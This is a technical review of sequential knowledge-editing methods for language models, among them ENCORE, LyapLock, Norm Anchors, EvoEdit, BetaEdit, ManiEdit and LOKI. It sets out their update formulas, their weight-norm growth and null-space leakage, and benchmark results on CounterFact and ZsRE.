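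Early stopping ends the search once the new object is the most probable next token in every version of the prompt. For some models, the researchers allowed up to five further steps. On LLaMA3, early stopping raised AlphaEdit's efficacy after 10,000 edits from 72.67% to 88.43% and its success on paraphrases from 63.44% to 82.08%. It also cut the time per edit from 9.4 to 3.4 seconds. However, MEMIT's efficacy on GPT-2 XL fell from 94.04% to 91.43%.

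Gupta and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that overfitting damages the model, but smaller updates could also explain it. A shorter search usually ends closer to its starting value, which leaves a smaller residual and therefore a smaller update. Smaller updates disturb other keys less, whatever probability the model assigns to the new fact. Comparing early stopping with a full search whose residual is scaled down to the same length would separate the effect of overfitting from that of update size.

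### When edited layers outweigh the rest

In LLaMA3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8. After 10,000 edits, the norms of these matrices were more than 10 times their original size under MEMIT and about twice their original size under AlphaEdit. The norms rose with every update, while the matrices in neighbouring layers stayed the same.

This matters because each attention and feed-forward part of a transformer adds a vector to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model predicts the next token. Just before the prediction, the model rescales the total to a standard length, so if a few layers produce much longer vectors, the other layers have less influence on the prediction.

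Suppose the edited layers contribute a vector of length 1 and the rest of the model contributes a perpendicular vector of length 9. Rescaling their sum to length 1 gives the two parts lengths of 0.11 and 0.99. Doubling the edited layers' output changes these lengths only to 0.22 and 0.98, but a tenfold increase changes them to 0.74 and 0.67, so the edited layers' part becomes the larger one.

Gupta and colleagues checked this on 30,000 Wikipedia examples by adding up the norms of all the vectors and computing each part's share. In the unedited model, layer 8's feed-forward output accounted for 1% of the total. Its share rose to 7% after AlphaEdit and to almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the edited layers together accounted for 85%. AlphaEdit is meant to leave outputs for ordinary Wikipedia text almost unchanged, so the rise to 7% shows that this protection had partly failed by 10,000 edits.

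The researchers call this growth "importance hacking" and argue that these editors succeed because of it, since larger outputs from the edited layers can override what the rest of the model contributes. The evidence that the growth does harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps. ENCORE keeps the shares close to those of the unedited model and still writes more facts than plain MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so successful editing does not require the growth.

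### ENCORE's norm penalty

ENCORE combines early stopping with MEMIT's objective and a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the update, which is the sum of its squared entries:

minimise λₚ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λₙ‖Δ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λₚK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹.

This formula differs from MEMIT's only in the explicit weight λₚ and the ridge term λₙI. For LLaMA3 on CounterFact, λₚ is 15,000 and λₙ is 20. If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over the preserved keys, as in MEMIT's code, the ridge term outweighs the preservation term only in directions with an eigenvalue below 20/15,000, or about 0.0013. General text hardly uses these directions, so MEMIT does little to limit updates there. AlphaEdit moves its updates into a set of directions that includes these.

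Gupta and colleagues describe the penalty as a limit on how far the weights move from their original values. But their solution computes the residual from the same matrix that the penalty refers to. After the first batch, that is correct only if the matrix is the current, edited one. In that case, the penalty limits each update separately, and the total change can keep growing. A penalty on the distance from the unedited model would add a term that pulls the weights back toward it. AlphaEdit already has a ridge term that limits each update separately, and its matrices still doubled in norm.

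The table shows results on LLaMA3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits. EMMET is a version of ROME that can write facts in batches.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.68 | 49.29 | 51.31 | 373 |
| MEMIT, early stopping | 65.78 | 57.58 | 50.25 | 561 |
| MEMIT, norm penalty | 85.72 | 77.08 | 58.45 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.77 | 78.19 | 60.07 | 524 |
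| AlphaEdit | 72.67 | 63.44 | 52.90 | 466 |
| AlphaEdit, early stopping | 88.43 | 82.08 | 56.50 | 565 |
| EMMET, early stopping | 92.96 | 86.12 | 55.74 | 565 |

The norm penalty accounts for most of the gain in editing scores, but on its own it leaves the generated text as repetitive as MEMIT's. Early stopping fixes the repetition. EMMET with early stopping scores slightly higher on editing than ENCORE, with a harmonic mean of 74.4 compared with 73.7.

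ENCORE's main advantage is that general ability stayed near its original level on six tasks throughout the 10,000 edits. Each task had only 100 test questions, so chance could move a single score by several points and hide a small decline.

The penalty does not work with every editor. When Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET on LLaMA-2, even the best setting lowered the overall score from 76.3 to 74.1 and made general ability worse. They offer no theoretical explanation.

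### A norm penalty, sparsity and a cap

ENCORE's penalty is part of the optimisation, so the editor finds the update with the best balance between size and accuracy. RECT also reduces the norm, but it does so by deleting entries from a finished update, which can undo cancellations that protected other keys.

PRUNE limits only the largest singular values of the summed updates. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of all the squared singular values, so a hundred components just below PRUNE's limit σmax could together have a norm of almost 10σmax, and PRUNE would reduce none of them. ENCORE's penalty counts all of them, but it applies to each update separately and does not restrain the accumulated sum, as PRUNE does.

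Gupta and colleagues did not test RECT or PRUNE. A study from May 2025 did, on the same scale.

### LyapLock limits the long-run damage

*LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) limits damage to preserved knowledge over the whole sequence of edits. After each batch, it measures the preservation loss, PL = ‖WK₀ − V₀‖², where W is the newly edited matrix and V₀ holds the outputs of the unedited model. Edits should write new facts as accurately as possible while keeping the long-run average of PL below a threshold D, which is set to a multiple of the loss after the first update.

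Future edits are unknown, so the editor cannot solve this problem in advance. Wang and colleagues use Lyapunov optimisation, a technique from control theory that keeps a running account of how far the constraint has been exceeded. With their settings, the account amounts to a changing weight w on the preserved keys:

w(next) = max(w + PL/D − 1, 1).

The weight w starts at 1. If the loss reaches 2D, w rises to 2, and the next update gives more priority to protecting preserved knowledge. If the loss is then 1.5D, w rises to 2.5. It falls only when the loss drops below D. The proof shows that the average loss stays within the limit as long as w grows more slowly than the number of updates, although the loss can exceed D for a while.

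Each update has the solution

Δ = [R K₁ᵀ + (Vₚ − WKₚ)Kₚᵀ + w(V₀ − WK₀)K₀ᵀ] (K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + wK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where W is now the matrix before the update, and Kₚ and Vₚ hold the keys and target values of earlier edits. The second and third terms in the square brackets are errors that have already accumulated. MEMIT and AlphaEdit assume that these errors are zero, so they only try to avoid further damage, whereas LyapLock also repairs old damage, both to earlier edits and to general knowledge.

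The comparison used 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Each cell gives efficacy and specificity.

| Model | RECT | PRUNE | AlphaEdit | LyapLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 54.58 / 49.41 | 50.12 / 51.18 | 72.60 / 52.98 | 94.61 / 69.01 |
| GPT-J | 50.42 / 54.82 | 51.27 / 52.60 | 89.90 / 58.79 | 99.00 / 68.21 |
| GPT-2 XL | 84.93 / 56.42 | 60.82 / 52.70 | 92.42 / 56.86 | 94.76 / 60.74 |

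AlphaEdit's scores on LLaMA3 are within 0.1 points of those Gupta and colleagues measured, so its decline between 3,000 and 10,000 edits is well supported. PRUNE and RECT both score close to the minimum on LLaMA3 and GPT-J, but RECT still works on GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models.

The two studies disagree about MEMIT on the other dataset, ZsRE. For LLaMA3 after 10,000 edits, Gupta and colleagues report an efficacy of 96.45%, which is higher than ENCORE's, but Wang and colleagues report zero. Both used batches of 100, so some other difference in their setups must explain the gap.

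Wang and colleagues also tracked the preservation loss. RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit slowed its growth but did not stop it, while LyapLock held it at the threshold. On six language-understanding tasks, LLaMA3 kept some ability for longer with RECT and AlphaEdit than with the other baselines, but by 10,000 edits its scores had fallen almost to zero with every baseline. With LyapLock, it still performed well after 20,000 edits.

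This supports the view that accumulated damage to preserved outputs causes collapse, but it does not isolate that damage as the cause, because LyapLock both adjusts the weight on preserved knowledge and repairs earlier edits. Adding LyapLock to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE improved their editing scores by an average of 9.76%, which also combines the effects of both changes.

### Norm Anchors: growth that feeds on itself

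Neither ENCORE nor LyapLock explains why edited matrices grow so quickly. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, from February 2026, traces the growth to the search for target values. For a rank-one update without the weighting by preserved keys, the squared norm of the matrix changes by an exact amount:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

Here v_old is the matrix's output at the key k before the edit, and v_new is the target value. The formula holds because the update replaces the output along k and leaves outputs at perpendicular keys unchanged. For example, if k, v_old and v_new have lengths 1, 3 and 5, the squared norm rises by 25 − 9 = 16. The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever v_new is longer than v_old.

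The researchers measured both lengths while editing LLaMA3 and GPT-J sequentially. As the matrix grew, the old values became longer, and the new values lengthened even faster. This creates a feedback loop. A larger matrix gives longer outputs, the search starts from these outputs and finds even longer targets, and writing those targets into the matrix enlarges it again.

The growth compounds. If the squared norm rises by 0.1% per edit, the norm is 1.6 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 12 times after 5,000. Measurements with MEMIT fit an exponential curve well. The linear limit on norm growth from *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* does not apply because it assumes bounded residuals, and in this loop the residuals grow with the matrix.

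RECT and the ridge terms in AlphaEdit and ENCORE limit each update, which slows the loop but does not stop it, because the search still starts from inflated outputs. The proposed remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, changes the target value instead. Before sequential editing begins, the researchers make 1,000 trial edits on the original model and record the typical length τ of the target values. During the sequence, they rescale every new target to length τ and keep its direction. The old values still lengthen when the matrix grows, but the new ones do not, so the norm settles at a finite level.

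The researchers then ran four editors with and without this anchoring on CounterFact, one fact per update. The table gives the number of edits at which the overall score first dropped to 60 or below.

| Editor | LLaMA3 | LLaMA3, anchored | GPT-J | GPT-J, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
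| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none by 20,877 | 17,000 | none by 20,877 |

On LLaMA3, RECT and PRUNE lasted no longer than plain MEMIT, though RECT helped on GPT-J. The researchers used the version of PRUNE in AlphaEdit's code, so PRUNE's result is not independent of the earlier comparisons.

Every editor lasted longer with anchoring, but MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT still collapsed on LLaMA3 by 1,500 edits. AlphaEdit without anchoring lasted longer than those three did with it. The feedback loop is therefore only part of the problem, and something in AlphaEdit, whether its projection or its protection of earlier edits, prevents damage that fixing the target length does not.

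With both, LLaMA3 had an efficacy of 97.95% and a specificity of 60.44% after all 20,877 edits in the CounterFact dataset, compared with 66.27% and 49.98% for AlphaEdit alone. Qwen2.5 benefited much less. Its efficacy rose from 84.59% to 90.44%, but its success on paraphrases fell from 58.41% to 55.05%.

Anchoring did not reduce AlphaEdit's efficacy on individual edits, even though it usually shortens the target. In 1,000 separate edits to the original LLaMA3, efficacy was 98% without anchoring and 99% with it. The exact length also mattered little. With lengths between 4.6 and 6.0 instead of the default 5.3, the overall score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9.

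The effect of edit order is further evidence for the loop. The researchers sorted 4,000 edits by the size of the update each would need on the original model. With the largest first, AlphaEdit's overall score after 1,500 edits was 54.7, compared with 81.8 in the default order. Anchoring raised the largest-first score to 87.7. The first 1,500 facts differ between the two orders, so harder facts could explain part of the drop, but anchoring removed the whole drop.

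ENCORE lasted much longer than MEMIT but eventually failed too. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base, it collapsed at around 25,000 single edits. Its average score after 32,541 edits was 3.8 without anchoring and 63.5 with it. LyapLock's average scores in the same test were 49.0 and 60.5.

LyapLock did much worse in another of their tests, with an efficacy of only 37.40% on LLaMA3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with the 94.61% that Wang and colleagues had reported. Specificity was about 70% in both studies and the generated text remained fluent, so the model had not collapsed. Many of the edits had failed, as would happen if the threshold D were too strict. A poor choice of threshold is plausible because the researchers had no official settings for their main models.

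### Lifelong normalisation and perpendicular updates

In May 2026, Ma, Chen and colleagues, none of whom worked on PRUNE, published *More Edits, More Stable*, a study of two editors from 2025, UltraEdit and RLEdit. Both editors control the size of their targets from the start and survive tens of thousands of edits. Both also use a step that the researchers call lifelong normalisation.

These editors compute the value gradient instead of searching for a target value. The value gradient is the direction of change in the layer's output that would make the new answer more or less likely. The editors keep a running mean and standard deviation of the gradients from all edits so far, subtract the mean from each new gradient and divide by the standard deviation. A ridge regression then turns the result into an update. As with norm anchors, the typical size of a target no longer grows when the matrix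 or its gradients grow.

Subtracting the mean also makes different updates less alike. Suppose two edits have the gradients (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.9. If the running mean is (3, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. The mean is a change that every edit would otherwise repeat, so removing it makes the updates reinforce one another less. The sum of a hundred perpendicular updates of equal size has 10 times the norm of one update, compared with 100 times if the updates were identical.

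Ma and colleagues prove that the updates have bounded norms and that updates for unrelated facts become perpendicular on average. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing continues. This assumption is partly circular, because the distribution settles only if the updates are already well behaved. The researchers therefore tracked the running estimates and found that the changes in them shrank quickly.

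The study tested the predictions with 20,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100. On GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed near zero with normalisation and moved far from zero without it. On LLaMA3, updates stayed bounded in size, whereas AlphaEdit's grew steadily, as expected from the feedback loop. The study did not include RECT or PRUNE.

Perpendicular updates do not guarantee that earlier facts are preserved. Two updates are perpendicular if either their output directions or their input directions are. But a later update leaves an earlier fact's value unchanged only if it has no effect when applied to that fact's key, and that depends on the input directions. In the example, if the two facts share a key, the first fact's value shifts by the full amount of the second update, though in a new direction.

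The researchers also built StableEdit, an improved version of UltraEdit that starts with about 2,000 warm-up edits and accounts for correlations between gradient entries. The table gives the efficacy of AlphaEdit and StableEdit, in that order, after 20,000 edits. FEVER consists of claims that the model has to judge true or false, and UltraEditBench consists of facts from Wikidata.

| Model | ZsRE | FEVER | UltraEditBench |
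|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 / 87.4 | 0.0 / 98.4 | 0.0 / 85.0 |
| LLaMA3 | 86.1 / 90.6 | 6.4 / 97.9 | 4.5 / 88.9 |
| GPT-J | 50.2 / 82.1 | 1.9 / 98.4 | 22.2 / 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.3 / 80.4 | 32.8 / 99.1 | 17.4 / 80.3 |

AlphaEdit's results depend heavily on the model and dataset. The researchers used the settings from the original AlphaEdit paper, which did not cover Mistral or Qwen2.5, so better tuning might have improved the results on those two models. Poor tuning is less likely to explain the failures on LLaMA3 and GPT-J.

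With lifelong normalisation, earlier edits can help later ones. Edits in the second half of a sequence succeeded more often when the first half had been applied than when it was skipped, because the running statistics were more accurate. With AlphaEdit, by contrast, every edit leaves less room for the next.

Removing normalisation from StableEdit on Mistral seems to have left the model intact but stopped the edits from having any effect. Efficacy fell from 78.90% to 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model, and the other scores also returned to their original levels. This is probably because the step size suits normalised gradients and is far too small for raw ones. Ma and colleagues call normalisation indispensable because performance "collapses" when they remove it, but the experiment shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to write facts at all, not that normalisation prevents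 collapse.

Normalisation was not enough in the harder test from *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. After 20,877 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, made one at a time, UltraEdit had an efficacy of 60.06% and a specificity of 43.88%, and RLEdit did little better. Efficacy was higher on ZsRE, at 77.61% for UltraEdit and 81.59% for RLEdit. Ma and colleagues did not use CounterFact, and they wrote 100 facts per update, so each ridge regression balanced many facts at once.

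## From October 2025: leaks in the null space and projectors that are updated

AlphaEdit's projector never changes, so only a penalty protects the facts written later. In October 2025, Lyu and colleagues proposed EvoEdit, which updates the projector after every batch so that earlier edits get the same strict protection as general text. In May 2026, BetaEdit addressed the more basic fault that the space AlphaEdit projects into is not really a null space.

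### EvoEdit removes the directions that edits have used

Let K hold the keys of the facts EvoEdit has just written. Before the next batch, it updates the projector P in three steps:

1. Compute PK, the part of those keys that lies in directions that are still free.
2. Take the singular value decomposition of PK and collect the directions in key space whose singular values exceed a small threshold, as columns of a matrix Q.
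3. Replace P with P − QQᵀ.

With a threshold of zero, the new projector removes every component along the old keys, so no later update can change the outputs there. EvoEdit therefore needs no history penalty. For the next batch, with keys K₁ and residuals R, the update is

Δ = R (K₁ᵀPK₁ + λI)⁻¹ K₁ᵀP.

This is AlphaEdit's solution without the term for history keys, rearranged so that the matrix to invert has one row per fact in the batch. AlphaEdit's matrix has one row per entry of a key, or 14,336 rows for LLaMA3.

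In the three-dimensional example used for AlphaEdit, general text used only the first direction. If an earlier edit has the key (0, 1, 0), EvoEdit also removes the second direction, so a new fact with the key (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) can use only the third. With λ = 0.01, the update still writes 96% of the edit and leaves the earlier fact unchanged, whereas with AlphaEdit's penalty it shifted by 1.5% of the residual. But EvoEdit cannot write a new fact with the key (0.8, 0.6, 0) at all.

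Strict protection also has limited capacity. Each edit can use up one direction, so 10,000 edits could use up 10,000 of LLaMA3's 14,336. That many are available only because AlphaEdit's default projector, which EvoEdit starts from, is close to the identity matrix and leaves most directions free. The threshold in step 2 slows the loss of directions but slightly weakens protection. The tests stop at 10,000 edits, before the shortage would become acute.

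### EvoEdit's gains depend on the model

The table shows CounterFact results in batches, under the pairwise rule. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

| Model and number of edits | AlphaEdit | EvoEdit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, 2,000 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.7 / 94.9 / 70.0 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, 2,000 | 99.4 / 96.7 / 64.7 | 99.8 / 97.3 / 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2,000 | 99.6 / 79.8 / 82.7 | 99.5 / 82.5 / 82.7 |
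| GPT-J, 2,000 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 95.9 / 75.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2,000 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 99.3 / 93.0 / 66.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 10,000 | 66.8 / 58.3 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 91.2 / 63.9 |

After 2,000 edits the two methods perform similarly, except that EvoEdit has higher specificity on the LLaMA models. Part of that gain may come from its ridge coefficient, which Lyu and colleagues raised to 4 for LLaMA3-8B and 3 for LLaMA3.2-3B but left at 1 for the other three models, where specificity hardly changed. A larger ridge coefficient makes updates smaller, so they disturb neighbouring facts less.

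The gap at 10,000 edits is much larger, and AlphaEdit's score there is fairly close to the 73% that two other groups measured. A retention test suggests that the updated projector explains the gap. Lyu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into LLaMA3 one at a time and then retested the first 100. With AlphaEdit, success on those facts had fallen by 53% on the original prompts and 34% on paraphrases, compared with 2% and 7% with EvoEdit.

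EvoEdit's advertised speed-up of up to 3.5 times covers only the matrix algebra, not the search for target values, which takes most of the time when batches are large. For 500 edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100, the algebra took 22.0 seconds with AlphaEdit and 8.9 with EvoEdit, but Fang and colleagues had needed about 220 seconds to run one batch from start to finish. The saving matters more when edits are made one at a time, where the algebra for 500 edits fell from 1,314 seconds to 662.

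Lyu and colleagues prove that, without a threshold, the projector blocks exactly the directions spanned by all keys so far. The keys of general text normally span the whole space, so this exact projector would be zero and no edit would be possible. EvoEdit works because it starts from AlphaEdit's thresholded projector, so it also lets through whatever that projector fails to block.

### How much the thresholded null space leaks

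In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured what gets through. They define knowledge leakage as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖,

where Δ is the sum of all updates so far and V₀ holds the original outputs at the preserved keys. This is the square root of LyapLock's preservation loss. If AlphaEdit's guarantee held, it would stay at zero. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 it grew steadily, with or without the history penalty, and it was often higher than MEMIT's.

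The leak comes from directions with small but non-zero eigenvalues, because AlphaEdit treats any eigenvalue below 0.02 as zero. An update of size 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 produces a leakage of √0.01, or 0.1. A thousand such updates that reinforce one another produce a leakage of 100.

AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT because it drops MEMIT's K₀K₀ᵀ penalty on updates. MEMIT multiplies K₀K₀ᵀ by 15,000, so it applies a penalty weight of 150 to updates along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01. AlphaEdit has only its ridge term, with a weight of 10 in the settings Liu and colleagues use. If both methods scale K₀K₀ᵀ in the same way, MEMIT restrains updates more strongly in every direction with an eigenvalue between about 0.0007 and AlphaEdit's threshold of 0.02. Above that threshold, AlphaEdit blocks updates completely.

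### A theorem about the total weight change

Liu and colleagues' theorem about the history penalty compares two versions of MEMIT that write one fact at a time. The history-aware version computes

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ (kₜkₜᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

and the other version leaves out KₚKₚᵀ. The theorem states that after any number of edits greater than one, the sum of the history-aware updates has the smaller Frobenius norm.

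The argument uses the fact that the squared norm of a sum of updates equals the sum of their squared norms plus twice the sum of the inner products of each pair. The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The history term reduces the inner products between updates.

The proof assumes that no two updates conflict, meaning that no pair has a negative inner product. Without this assumption, an edit that moves the capital of France to London and another that moves it back could cancel out. The condition is hard to meet, because the inner product of two unrelated updates should be slightly negative about as often as it is slightly positive, and 2,000 edits form about two million pairs. The strict inequality also fails if the keys do not overlap, because the history term then changes nothing.

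The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. On LLaMA3, the total change from the history-aware updates stayed smaller throughout 2,000 edits, and the gap widened as the sequence grew, as expected if new keys overlap with more and more old ones.

### BetaEdit restores the penalty and refreshes the projector

BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It brings back MEMIT's penalty on the preserved keys, and it extends the projector to cover earlier edits. Both use one matrix that collects everything to be protected:

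C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ.

The update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹,

where λ₂ = 10 is the ridge term. BetaEdit builds P from the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalues below 0.02. Recomputing P after every edit would be slow, so it does this once every 1,000 edits. Until the next refresh, only the penalty protects the newest facts.

The restored penalty matters because general text uses some directions below the threshold more than others. Suppose P leaves two directions, with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.0001, and a new key has a component of 0.6 in each. With a ridge term of 0.01, projection alone gives the update r(0.82, 0.82), which writes 99% of the edit and leaks 0.083 times the residual. Adding the penalty with λ₁ = 100 shifts the update toward the direction that general text uses less, giving r(0.03, 1.55). This still writes 95% of the edit but leaks 0.016 times the residual.

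In the published formulas, λ₁ also affects the projector. Multiplying K₀K₀ᵀ by 500 before applying a threshold of 0.02 removes every direction whose original eigenvalue is above 0.00004, which is far stricter than AlphaEdit's rule. Some of the benefit that Liu and colleagues attribute to the penalty could therefore come from the stricter projector.

LangEdit, a 2025 method for editing facts in several languages, already recomputes its projector from the full matrix after every edit. It collapsed within 2,000 edits when Lyu and colleagues tested it on LLaMA3, which they blame on rounding errors in decomposing a matrix whose eigenvalues differ widely in size. BetaEdit decomposes the same kind of matrix without collapsing, so rounding errors do not rule out the approach.

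### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit with one fact per update on Qwen3-4B, GPT-J and LLaMA3. They scored both datasets by the model's top prediction, so a collapsed model gets zero. The table gives efficacy after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

| Editor | LLaMA3, CounterFact | LLaMA3, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | 84.0 / 0 / 0 | 86.0 / 0 / 0 | 82.0 / 0 / 0 |
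| PRUNE | 88.0 / 0 / 0 | 90.0 / 0 / 0 | 87.0 / 0 / 0 |
| MEMIT, history-aware | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0 | 98.5 / 97.0 / 93.2 | 97.8 / 74.5 / 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 / 0 / 0 | 86.0 / 84.2 / 0 | 98.9 / 95.9 / 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 | 98.0 / 97.4 / 96.6 | 98.8 / 96.6 / 86.0 |

RECT and PRUNE ran without any protection for earlier edits, while the other three methods had it. RECT and PRUNE's scores of zero at 5,000 edits show that neither method can replace such protection. They don't show whether sparse updates or smaller singular values would help an editor that already has it. Nearly all of the two methods' scores on these two models are whole numbers, which suggests rounding, so the small gap between RECT and PRUNE at 300 edits means little.

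The contrast between MEMIT and AlphaEdit is more informative, because both had the history penalty. After 5,000 edits on LLaMA3 with CounterFact, MEMIT still wrote 87.1% of them, while AlphaEdit had collapsed. That fits the leakage diagnosis, since MEMIT penalises changes at the preserved keys and AlphaEdit protects them only by projection. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, so a penalty is not always safer. AlphaEdit also lasted much longer on GPT-J than on LLaMA3 in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*.

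On LLaMA3, BetaEdit leads history-aware MEMIT by only 1.9 points on CounterFact at 5,000 edits and by 3.4 points on ZsRE at 10,000. Its only decisive lead is on CounterFact at 10,000 edits, where history-aware MEMIT scores zero. Tuning may explain part of that gap, since history-aware MEMIT handled 10,000 CounterFact edits in the study of geometry-aware regularisation, which gave the preserved keys a larger weight.

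BetaEdit also deteriorates, though it does not collapse. On LLaMA3 with CounterFact, its specificity fell from 19.0% after 300 edits to 10.2% after 10,000, compared with about 22% for the unedited model. The MMLU score held up better, at 57.4% after 10,000 edits.

### Removing one part of BetaEdit

Liu and colleagues removed each change in turn to see which one matters. The table gives efficacy after 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit has neither change, so its scores from the main test serve as a baseline.

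| Version | LLaMA3, CounterFact | LLaMA3, ZsRE | Qwen3, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| Without the restored penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Without earlier edits in the projector | 0 | 0 | 92.7 | 96.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 95.9 |

Each change looks essential on LLaMA3 but not on GPT-J. On ZsRE, however, removing either change brings LLaMA3's efficacy to zero, even though AlphaEdit, which lacks both, reaches 84.2%. This could happen if the settings were tuned for the complete method and suit the reduced versions badly, so the zeros probably exaggerate how much each change contributes.

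Better evidence for the updated projector comes from adding it to other editors. Liu and colleagues combined it with MEMIT, its relative PMET, and EMMET, and all three remained effective through 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J and LLaMA3. Without it, all three scored zero on LLaMA3 by that point. The projector has to be updated during the sequence of edits. In a run of 5,000 edits to LLaMA3 without updates, efficacy and specificity dropped almost to zero.

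The penalty weight λ₁ also needs tuning. In the same setting, a weight of 0 or 10 led to collapse. A weight of 10,000 preserved unrelated facts but left too little freedom to write new ones.

### Edits that share a key

All of these methods rely on different facts having different keys. Edits from CounterFact and ZsRE easily meet this condition because each concerns a different subject. Liu and colleagues tested a harder case by taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject. That token is often a common word such as "is", so many edits have similar keys. The table gives efficacy on LLaMA3 with CounterFact.

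| Source of the key | History-aware | 300 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | No | 26.3 | 0 |
| Last token of the prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| Subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| Subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |

History-aware editing doubles efficacy at 300 edits even with overlapping keys, but only delays the collapse. GPT-J and Qwen3 show the same pattern. When keys nearly coincide, protecting the old facts keeps the new ones from being written, and a stricter projector makes this worse.

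Several edits about one subject should cause the same problem, because their keys are almost the same. Liu and colleagues list this case and long prompts that mention several subjects as limitations, but tested neither. The last-token experiment is an imperfect substitute because it also moves the edit to a different place in the computation, which could reduce efficacy even without overlap.

### ManiEdit constrains updates only for earlier edits

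Overlapping keys are hard to avoid when the new knowledge is a passage of text. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) splits each passage into chunks and takes a key from the end of each one. To find distinctive keys, it scores every token by kᵀΣ⁻¹k, where k is the token's key and Σ is the average of kkᵀ over general text. The score is high when a key points in directions that general text seldom uses, and the method places the chunk boundaries at the highest-scoring tokens.

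ManiEdit protects general text with a penalty and earlier edits with a projector, the reverse of AlphaEdit. The penalty is MEMIT's under another name. The projector starts as the identity matrix, and each new edit removes the directions of its keys, much as in EvoEdit. The ManiEdit paper compared all four combinations of penalty and projector over 500 edits from UnKEBench, a collection of false passages. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how close the generated text is in meaning to the target. Higher is better.

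| General text | Earlier edits | LLaMA3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | Penalty (as in AlphaEdit) | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Penalty | Penalty (as in history-aware MEMIT) | 4.0 | 46.7 |
| Projector | Projector (as in EvoEdit) | 8.2 | 43.7 |
| Penalty | Projector (ManiEdit) | 76.2 | 76.6 |

The difference is large, although the first row does not fairly represent AlphaEdit because that version has no ridge term. The result fits the leakage findings. A thresholded projector protects general text only crudely, because such text uses every direction to some degree. But a few hundred edits occupy a small, well-defined set of directions that a projector can remove.

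ManiEdit does not remove the leaks completely, because it applies its solution without multiplying it by P at the end. Liu and colleagues compared each update's effect at all earlier keys with its effect at its own keys. The median ratio was 9.02 without the projector and 0.305 with it, about 30 times smaller. The longest test covered 1,000 passages, so there is no evidence yet on sequences as long as BetaEdit's.

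### LOKI uses the null space of the weights

The methods described so far need a sample of general text to compute K₀K₀ᵀ. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, June 2026) does not. For each fact, it chooses which layers to edit, trains them by gradient descent and projects every gradient into the null space of the weight matrix W itself. This null space always exists because W has more inputs than outputs. In LLaMA3, it has at least 10,240 of the 14,336 input dimensions.

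The justification is a theorem that every direction perpendicular to all the keys seen in training lies in the null space of W. The proof assumes that the weights started near zero and that the keys hardly changed during training. Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't show that restricting updates to W's null space protects knowledge, because that space can also contain many directions in which preserved keys have nonzero components. Suppose W is the single row (1, 0) and a preserved key is (1, 1), with output 1. The direction (0, 1) is in W's null space, but adding (0, 0.5) to W changes the output to 1.5.

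LOKI nevertheless did well in fairly short tests. After 1,000 single ZsRE edits to LLaMA3, it wrote 91% of the facts and left 88% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 76% and 65% for AlphaEdit. The projection alone, used with AlphaEdit's fixed layers, raised the share of unchanged answers from 20% to 85%.

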